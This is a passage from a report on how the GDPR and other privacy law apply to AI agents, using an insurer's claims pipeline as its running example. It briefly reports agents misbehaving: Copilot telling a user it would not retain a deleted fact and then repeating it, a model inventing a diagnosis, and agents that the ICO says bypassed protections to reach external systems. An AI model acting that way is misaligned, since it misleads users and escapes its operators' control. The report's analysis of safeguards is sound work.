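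Using a product's own deletion controls is more effective but still incomplete. After Jarin and colleagues deleted all memory and chats, average leakage was 2.1% for Claude, 3.7% for Gemini, 10.4% for Copilot, 15.4% for Replika and 17.8% for ChatGPT. Some attributes, such as relationship status, are easy to guess, so the lowest figures may partly reflect luck. Partial deletion can leave the same fact stored elsewhere. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) shows Copilot removing a fact from its saved memories, telling the user it would not retain it, and then mentioning it again because it was still in the chat history.

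Even if every copy is deleted, other records may reveal the fact. An agent could infer the son's antidepressant from monthly pharmacy payments and visits to a pain clinic. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) hid 456 secrets in long conversations, along with ordinary messages that together implied them. After the researchers deleted the messages that stated a secret, assistants using the simplest memory design answered 57% to 60% of questions about the secrets, down from 91% to 95%. But across all the memory designs, the same models worked out 85% to 99% of the secrets when given the surviving related records directly. Deleting ten more messages chosen by a model reduced this to between 39% and 76%. The insurer therefore can't prove deletion by asking an agent about the antidepressant and getting no answer.

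A request can also arrive while an agent is still running. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting Without Restarting* that deleting the stored memory did not change what a running agent leaked, because the information was already in its summaries and plans. Their method returns the agent to the point just before the data entered and repeats the rest of the run without it. If an agent read a medical report at step 20 and has reached step 25, it repeats steps 20 to 25. The method can't undo an email that the agent has already sent.

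None of these tests reproduces the insurer's pipeline. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies gaps in earlier studies, including whether deletion reaches every agent in a distributed system and whether deleted data comes back.

### Deleting a key instead of every copy

Ameur and colleagues propose LinEra, a system that makes copies unreadable without having to find them. It encrypts each memory with a key computed from the keys of everything the model read when it wrote that memory. If the insurer destroys the key to the son's medical report, every note derived from the report becomes unreadable, even in old backups. In a test with 71 planted secrets, an attacker who had all the files and the current keys recovered 70 after ordinary deletion, 67 when each memory had its own independent key, and none with LinEra.

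The drawback is that it also erases memories that made no use of the deleted data. If a memory depends on f source messages, and a random share p of all messages is deleted, the probability that the memory survives is roughly:

(1 − p)^f

If 1% of messages are deleted, a note based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, compared with 16% for one based on 180. In the tests, deleting that share erased 73.0% of the memories when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it wrote notes from four messages at a time. Rewriting the lost summaries from the remaining messages took 19 minutes and restored the quality of the answers.

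LinEra can't reach data that has already left the system, such as the letter to the mother or any query sent to a search company. It also can't reach a second document that states the same fact.

### Full logs or deletion

Personal data is hardest to delete from logs, because the insurer needs them to explain the letter and the son may need them as evidence if he seeks compensation. In certain cases, such as when he needs the data for a legal claim, the GDPR lets the son ask for restriction instead of deletion, which means the insurer keeps the data but stops using it for other purposes.

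That helps with one complaint, but the insurer also has to decide what to log for everyone else. The AEPD warns that when one model serves several kinds of work, its logs can collect prompts from all of them. It advises that a shared component like this record only where each request came from and what type it was. The content can go into a separate log for each kind of work, each with its own rules.

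Four remedies reduce the conflict, and each takes something away from an investigator.

| Remedy | How the insurer would use it | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | Keep the step records apart from prompts and documents | Quick access, and the content once the insurer deletes it |
| Pseudonymised logs with a deletable key | Use codes for names and encrypt the text with a key for each patient | After the key is gone, the text and any link to the patient |
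| Short retention | Delete prompts after, say, 90 days | Evidence for complaints that arrive later |
| References in place of content | Record "report-8841" without copying the report | What the agent read, if someone has changed or deleted the report |

Deletable keys work well with a hash chain if the chain covers the encrypted text, because destroying a key then leaves every fingerprint valid. Fingerprints of unencrypted text would be riskier, because someone could calculate the fingerprints of a list of common diagnoses and look for a match. Records about two people are harder to delete. If the insurer encrypts the letter with the son's key and then destroys that key, the mother's copy becomes unreadable too.

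All four remedies can also prevent the insurer from rerunning the letter writer to test a suspected cause. The insurer could keep encrypted text on every claim for a short period and pause deletion when someone complains. This is a better compromise than keeping full text only for refused claims, where disputes seem most likely, because the insurer paid the son's claim and would no longer have the evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that some systems should not keep complete traces at all, because the likely harm exceeds their diagnostic value.

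### Separating memory by user, case and purpose

Requests become much easier to handle if agents never mix the data. The AEPD distinguishes memory for the whole organisation, for one kind of processing, for one case and for one user. At the insurer, a rule about reading older policies can be used for every claim. The date of the knee operation belongs to one case, and a handler's preference for short letters belongs to that handler. If these are kept in separate stores, code can prevent the physiotherapy run from opening notes about the knee, whereas in a single large store the agents decide which of them to use.

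Each item also needs a label. In *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025), every memory has a sensitivity score and a record of its origin, which the rules for forgetting then use. The insurer's label for the false note could look like this:

```json
{
  "note": "history of depression",
  "person": "patient-5520",
  "case": "claim-8841",
  "purpose": "decide-claim",
  "written_by": "policy-reader-8841",
  "sources": ["report-8841"],
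  "basis": "inferred",
  "sensitivity": "health",
  "expires": "2027-03-05"
}
```

The "person" field would have let the insurer find the note when the son asked for a copy. The "sources" field would have linked the note to the hospital's report, and the expiry date would have limited how long an unnoticed mistake could last. The "basis" field could have stopped the cascade in January if the insurer's software had refused to give agents any health information that another agent had inferred.

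An insurer may want agents to learn across claims to detect fraud or improve its work, but separation prevents this. The insurer may also have to rebuild a shared lesson when a claim behind it is deleted. If agents draw a lesson from 200 claims and 1% of all claims are later deleted, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 is among them. The AEPD asks whether an agent's memory needs the personal data of past customers at all. An employee can often write the lesson as a general rule that doesn't name anyone.

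The AEPD also suggests switching off persistent memory for some kinds of processing, or for risky parts of a task. This seems the best choice for routine claims, because the insurer's database already holds the policy, the payment and the decision, and the records checker can look them up when a new claim arrives.

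## Who is legally responsible along the chain

Suppose the son wants compensation for the letter that told his mother about a depression he never had. The insurer runs the claims pipeline, but an agent platform hosts it, a model provider supplies the language model, and other companies supply tools and data. He needs to know which of these companies is legally responsible for the letter.

### Why the agent is not responsible itself

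The policy reader agent cannot be held legally responsible for the diagnosis it invented, because an agent is not a legal person. It cannot own money, be sued or pay compensation. The GDPR puts its duties on people and organisations, mainly the controller. According to the AEPD, it makes no difference whether the controller uses agents or some other means. The ICO says that agents "are not and should not be considered as legal entities", even if organisations try to blame them for errors.

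The insurer arguably remains responsible even if its agents decide much of the "how". Ana Beduschi, a law professor at the University of Exeter, says in the university's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds* that agents may shape the processing by selecting methods and the order of tasks, but are still tools that people or organisations deploy. The insurer chose the purpose, the tools and the amount of supervision. The ICO points out that an organisation without full control over its agents still controls whether to deploy them and how much risk to accept. If the agents' autonomy moved responsibility elsewhere, the insurer could reduce its liability by supervising them less.

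*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that treating the agent as the controller's instrument settles who is liable for the processing, but not whether an action was authorised, proportionate or reversible. This overstates the gap, because the GDPR's rules on data minimisation and security restrict what the insurer may let its agents do, although they don't specify, for example, how many files an access token may open.

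*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the controller must use technical means to restrict what the AI can process, and that a policy of reviewing its decisions is not enough. It cites a legal finding that deploying AI without such restrictions breaches the controller's duty and also creates the circumstances for the harm. On this view, the insurer, as controller, may be at fault before any agent makes a mistake.

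### The role of each company

The AEPD says that if the insurer ran every part of the pipeline on its own computers, with no outside services, responsibility would need no further analysis. Most pipelines use outside services, and for these the regulator again compares the pipeline with the same job done without agents.

| Party | Its part in the knee claim | Likely role | What could change the role |
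|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Decides the claim and chooses the pipeline | Controller | Nothing that the agents do |
| Agent platform | Hosts the orchestrator and sub-agents | Processor | Using the claims to develop its own products |
| Model provider | Receives prompts from the platform | Sub-processor, meaning a processor that another processor engages | Training models on the prompts for its own purposes |
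| Tool provider | Searches for information or translates a report | Processor, or no role if it receives no personal data | Keeping the text for its own purposes |
| Outside register | Confirms the patient's address | Separate controller | Holding the data only on the insurer's behalf |
| Hospital | Sends the medical report | Separate controller | Holding the data only on the insurer's behalf |

A tool provider's role can change from one query to the next. For example, the policy reader might ask an outside service what a knee arthroscopy involves. If the service can't link the question to a user, it has no role under data protection law. If it stores the claims handler's earlier questions to give better answers, the AEPD treats it as a processor, because it now holds data about the handler. If the query includes the patient's details, the service is also a processor of those details.

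The model writes the query during the run, so the wording can determine whether the insurer needed a data protection contract with the service. The insurer should assume any tool that accepts free text may receive personal data.

The AEPD's classification fits a service that works only for the insurer. But many public search engines keep queries for their own purposes and would not sign a contract to act only on an insurer's instructions. *Engineering GDPR compliance in the age of agentic AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that translation and summarisation services may be processors or independent controllers. It cites the "functional test" of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators. Under this test, a company's role depends on what it does, whatever the contract calls it. If the service is an independent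 controller, an insurer that sends it a medical report is disclosing health data to a third party and needs a legal ground to do so.

Responsibility is simpler to assign when an agent requests data from a register. The AEPD describes an agent that fetches an employee's bill from a car rental company, and a healthcare provider's agent that sends treatment data to an insurer. In each case, it treats both organisations as controllers. In the same way, the register is responsible for determining whether it may release the patient's address, and the insurer for determining whether it may ask for it.

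Organisations can be joint controllers if they together decide the purposes and means of processing. This could happen if the insurer and the platform jointly developed a fraud detection service from past claims and each planned to use the results.

The AEPD expects the controller to document data flows and identify each party's role. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says a company that deploys an agent for a business client also needs to document its own assessment of whether it is a controller, a processor or a joint controller. A contract alone may not settle which role a company has. In its report on online advertising, the ICO says organisations need evidence about data sources, purposes and controls, and should not rely only on labels or a supplier's contractual assurances. The same approach seems just as sensible for medical claims.

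The AI Act's roles of provider and deployer are separate from the roles in the GDPR. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act does not try to regulate personal data comprehensively and leaves duties such as purpose limitation to the GDPR. A company can therefore be the provider of a model under the AI Act and a processor under the GDPR. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that such roles don't fit neatly across a whole agent workflow. The insurer therefore has to keep two lists of duties for the same suppliers, one for each law.

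### When an agent picks a supplier during a run

Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it engages another processor. If the authorisation is general rather than for a specific company, the processor must tell the controller about any new company in advance, so that the controller can object. The new company must accept the same data protection duties, and the first processor remains fully liable to the controller for what the new one does.

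Spawning a sub-agent does not by itself trigger this rule, because a processor is an organisation, not a piece of software. The platform can start forty records checkers on its own servers without adding a processor. A new party becomes involved only when a sub-agent sends personal data to another company.

Suppose a medical report arrives in Portuguese, and the orchestrator finds an online translation service in a directory of tools and sends it the report. The platform has engaged a new processor without telling the insurer, and nobody has signed a contract with the service. If the insurer ran the pipeline itself, it would not need anyone's authorisation to use the service, but it would still need a contract with it before sending the report.

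An allow-list prevents this. The insurer could approve two translation companies in advance and let the orchestrator choose between them during the run. This makes the pipeline less flexible, because the claim has to wait for an employee if neither company handles Portuguese.

The list also helps the controller meet its duty to tell people who receives their data. The AEPD says that if agents add recipients, the controller must inform the people concerned, which it can hardly do if it learns of a recipient only from the logs.

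An agent could also accept a service's terms by clicking a button. The AEPD warns that agents might give consent or enter into contracts by mistake or because of an attack, and says they should not be able to give consent automatically without some control. It also sees an opportunity for agents to monitor many suppliers' terms and alert staff to changes.

If the translation service is outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), sending it the report is also an international transfer. Unless an EU decision recognises the destination's level of protection, the insurer will usually need other safeguards, such as the European Commission's standard contractual clauses and an assessment of the risks. The AEPD says an organisation should consider redesigning its agents or choosing a different system if it lacks the required guarantees. The approved list should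 therefore include the country where each service processes the data.

### Setting the purpose before the plan exists

The GDPR's purpose limitation rule requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, by the law firm Bristows, explains that this is difficult because an organisation has to find a lawful basis, inform people and assess the risks before processing starts, but may be leaving the agent to decide the details of that processing.

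However, a purpose is less detailed than a plan. "Decide whether this policy covers this operation" is a specific purpose, and it stays the same whether the orchestrator checks the payment records or the policy terms first. A human claims handler doesn't write down every step in advance either.

The insurer could choose a much broader purpose, such as "manage customer relationships", to cover whatever the agents may do. The ICO identifies this as a risk and says organisations must have a clear purpose and communicate it. It also says they should not give agents access to information just because it might be useful later. The AEPD notes that using an agent is not a purpose in itself.

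Now suppose the orchestrator uses a past claim for therapy to suggest a higher premium for next year. That is a new purpose. Unless the person consents or a suitable law allows the new use, Article 6(4) requires the insurer to assess whether it is compatible with the original one. The assessment considers:

- the link between the two purposes
- the setting in which the insurer collected the data
- the type of data
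- the possible consequences for the person
- any safeguards, such as encryption.

Here, the use is probably incompatible because the link is weak, the data concerns health, and the person could have to pay more. The insurer would also need one of the special grounds for processing health data. An orchestrator should not make this legal judgement during a run. The insurer can make it once, in advance, and then deny the claims pipeline access to the pricing system.

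*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that India's data protection law has no compatibility test, so an organisation can use personal data for a new purpose only with consent or if the law lists that use. An insurer that used the same pipeline in the EU and India could not rely on its EU compatibility assessment in India.

Persistent memory is harder to reconcile with the rule. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says existing laws leave open the practical question of how to find a legal basis for memory with no specified purpose. If the insurer can't explain which later task needs a note about a patient, it will struggle to justify keeping the note.

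### Assessing a system that changes

A data protection impact assessment describes planned processing, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. The GDPR requires one before processing that is likely to create a high risk, including large-scale use of special category data. An insurer that handles 400 medical claims a day would almost certainly need one.

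In the AEPD's view, whether using agents makes an assessment compulsory depends on the processing and the type of system. A company that uses an agent to order office supplies may not need one. If an organisation has already assessed some processing and then introduces agents, the AEPD says it should review the assessment.

The assessment can't cover every possible run. A pipeline with ten tools can make 100,000 (10⁵) different sequences of five tool calls, even ignoring the contents of each call. But ten tools form only 45 pairs, so staff can check each one for dangerous combinations, such as reading medical reports and sending free-text emails. They can then assess the most that the pipeline could do within its limits, but this works only if software enforces those limits.

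The insurer also has to decide which changes require a new review. A new tool, supplier, type of data or model version should trigger one, but a new sub-agent of an approved type need not if it has no more access than the assessment assumed. The AEPD recommends tests and a study of incidents at other organisations when the possible impact justifies them. These would help in reviewing a new model version, which may behave differently even if its permissions stay the same.

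The AEPD distinguishes risks from "critical impacts", which are effects on people that are certain to occur. If every prompt includes the full medical report, the model provider will receive unnecessary health data with every claim. Because this effect is certain, the insurer has to show that sending the report is proportionate or change the design.

### Who pays the son

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, the son can claim compensation for financial loss or other harm, such as distress. He has to show that someone broke the GDPR and that this caused him damage. A controller involved in the unlawful processing is liable for that damage. A processor is liable only if it broke the GDPR's duties for processors or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. Either can escape liability by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

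The insurer would find that very hard to prove, because it chose to send every letter to the policyholder and it let the orchestrator pass the whole claim to each sub-agent. It can't avoid responsibility by showing that a language model invented the diagnosis.

The platform's liability depends on whether it followed the insurer's instructions. Suppose the insurer had told it to filter out any health information that an agent inferred, and the platform switched off the filter during an update. If a court awards the son €3,000, each company could be liable to him for the full amount. He can collect it from the insurer, which can then recover the platform's share, or €750 if the platform was responsible for a quarter of the damage.

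This means the son doesn't have to work out which company caused which part of his distress. The companies still need the logs to divide the cost between themselves. If the model provider is a sub-processor and fails in its duties, the platform is liable to the insurer for that failure, even if the insurer has no contract with the model provider.

### Whether existing law can cope

The regulators that have written about AI agents hold that existing law applies to these systems. In February 2026, the Dutch regulator warned that organisations remain fully accountable for the risks of highly autonomous agents, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*. Beduschi agrees that agents do not make the GDPR obsolete, but considers it a baseline that needs support from audits, continuous monitoring and assessments of people's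 rights.

In *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (2026), Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen see a growing mismatch between autonomous agents and laws such as the GDPR. Fenwick and Minssen are law professors, and Jurcys is a lawyer at the online marketplace Vinted. The National Law Review also published the full text as *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (2026).

Some researchers argue that the GDPR assumes a person decides beforehand which data to collect, how to use it and when to delete it. An agent with an open-ended goal chooses its own steps, so nobody can know these things in advance. They give the example of an agent that counts steps from a fitness tracker and later infers the user's mental health or a heart condition. They say such an agent cannot pause mid-task to assess whether the new use is compatible with the original purpose under Article 6(4).

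They also argue that the distinction between personal and non-personal data no longer holds, because agents combine apparently anonymous details into information about a person. They believe strict data minimisation is no longer feasible if society wants to use these systems' capabilities.

Nobody in this dispute proposes holding the agent liable. The disagreement is partly about whether agents have to be unpredictable. Fenwick and colleagues say agents' unpredictability is "by design". The AEPD says it comes from systems without adequate control over their information, services, memory and tasks, and is not inherent to agents.

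The routine knee claim supports the AEPD's position. The insurer knows the purpose, can list the fields and tools, and can accept that the order of the steps varies. The Portuguese report is only a slightly harder case, because the purpose stays the same and a list of approved services covers the new recipient.

The invented diagnosis gives Fenwick and colleagues more support. The policy reader used a permitted document for the permitted purpose, but its findings contained new health data. The model inferred that data without a tool call, so a gateway had nothing to block. The law still applies, and the insurer could use code to reject any finding that contains a diagnosis that isn't in the report. But this check runs after the inference, and it will miss some cases.

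The article's argument is most convincing for open-ended tasks. Suppose the insurer gives an agent access to the web and tells it to find out whether the son is exaggerating his pain. The agent might look at a patients' forum, his friends' holiday photos or an old news story, and the insurer couldn't say beforehand which personal data the agent would collect. The article gives a similar example of a web-searching agent that decides as it works what is relevant.

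The law doesn't necessarily have to change. The insurer could also conclude that it must not run this agent, or must limit it to a few named sources. Bristows suggests that there may need to be limits on what an organisation lets an agent do if the organisation couldn't meet its legal duties beforehand. So the dispute is also about values, namely whether privacy rules should be changed to allow open-ended agents or such agents should be kept within the current rules.

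Fenwick and colleagues mention the reply that a controller can declare a broad purpose at the outset. In response, they cite sceptics' concern that many platforms have already changed their privacy policies to use customers' data for AI training, often without giving them a meaningful way to refuse. This is a good reason to distrust broad purposes, but it doesn't show that narrow ones are impossible. A claims pipeline can have a narrow purpose, while a personal assistant that may do anything its user asks probably can't.

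The two sides are closer on remedies. Fenwick and colleagues want controls that work while the agent is running and more processing on local devices. IAPP's article on engineering compliance says that the GDPR is not obsolete, but that written policies and periodic audits are not enough. An insurer that enforces its field lists, scopes and approved services in software would be following both. It is still uncertain whether such controls would satisfy the law in a dispute, because regulators' guidance explains how they read the rules but doesn't bind the courts.

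### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general data protection law like the GDPR. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that most states still lack comprehensive privacy legislation and that the country has no legal framework for AI agents. The legal limits on an agent therefore depend heavily on the state and the type of data.

For a US health insurer, the main federal privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It treats a platform that handles patients' data for the insurer as a "business associate", which must sign a contract and has some direct legal duties. A subcontractor that receives the data must sign such a contract too. HIPAA also limits many uses and disclosures to the minimum necessary.

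HIPAA's rules for subcontractors resemble the European rules for chains of processors, but HIPAA does not itself require the insurer to authorise each subcontractor. An insurer that wants to approve translation services therefore has to include that right in its contract with the platform. A subcontractor that an agent finds during a run still needs a contract before it receives any patient data.

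*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* proposes a stricter default for US law. Agents could process personal data only as necessary for the task the user specified, unless the user gave informed consent to further processing. The paper concedes that the boundaries of a task are hard to establish. In the insurer's case, the user is the claims handler, who can't consent on the patient's behalf.

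### What regulators have done in 2026

Regulators have mostly published guidance and asked questions so far. The Spanish guidelines of February 2026 are the most detailed on legal roles. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes them as the first from an EU regulator to focus on how agent systems are built, not just on their outputs.

On 25 August, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published guidance with nine recommendations, including clear rules on which information and systems an agent may access for each purpose. The commissioner's press release, *Privacy Commissioner's Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases* (2026), lists excessive access, inaccurate data and "function creep", the gradual use of data for new purposes, among the risks. It also announces three breaches of Hong Kong's privacy law, but these involved domestic workers who gave their employers' details to lenders, not AI agents.

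Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at KAIST in South Korea, surveyed 15 organisations in Korea and abroad that develop or use AI. *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대* (최, 2026) reports that Kim presented the results on 23 September at a meeting organised by South Korea's privacy regulator. The organisations named several issues on which they found the rules unclear.

| Unclear issue | Organisations, out of 15 |
|---|---|
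| The parties' legal roles and who is responsible | 8 |
| How far users can pass their permissions to an agent | 7 |
| The purposes for which they may use data that AI creates or combines | 6 |
| How long to keep conversations and long-term memory | 6 |

The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, but it does show that regulators' general statements about responsibility have left some organisations unsure how to divide it. Kim recommended that the regulator's guide, planned for publication at the end of 2026, specify how developers, service operators and outside tool providers share responsibility, and which tasks agents may do without approval.

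The UK regulator, the ICO, ran a call for evidence from 8 October to 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counts 30 requests across six themes. The ICO asked what developers should tell organisations that deploy their agents so that they can set out controller and processor roles. It also asked for real examples of compatibility assessments for new purposes, and asked whether uncertainty about data protection had delayed or stopped deployments. The answers could help show how much of the supposed mismatch organisations encounter in practice.

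The call creates no new duties. As Rijo explains, the legal weight will come from the planned statutory code, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

The ICO has also made enquiries about recent tests and deployments of agents. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. The regulator said that agents in some reported cases had bypassed protections and reached external systems. An enquiry is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The ICO is also formally investigating xAI, but that investigation concerns its Grok chatbot and started separately.

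Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies for the EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) warns about agents that people connect to their email and private messages. Such an agent can also read what other people have written, probably without their knowledge.

Several companies had planned to train their models on data from private messages obtained through agents or similar tools, but committed not to after talks with the regulator. The Commission said such training does not comply with the GDPR and that it would take further action where necessary. It did not announce a fine or a formal finding of breach against a named company.

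The Irish concern could also affect the son. If his mother has connected an AI assistant to her mailbox, the assistant can read the insurer's letter about his supposed depression. The insurer may later correct its own records and those of its suppliers, but it has no contract with the assistant's provider and may never learn that the provider received the letter.
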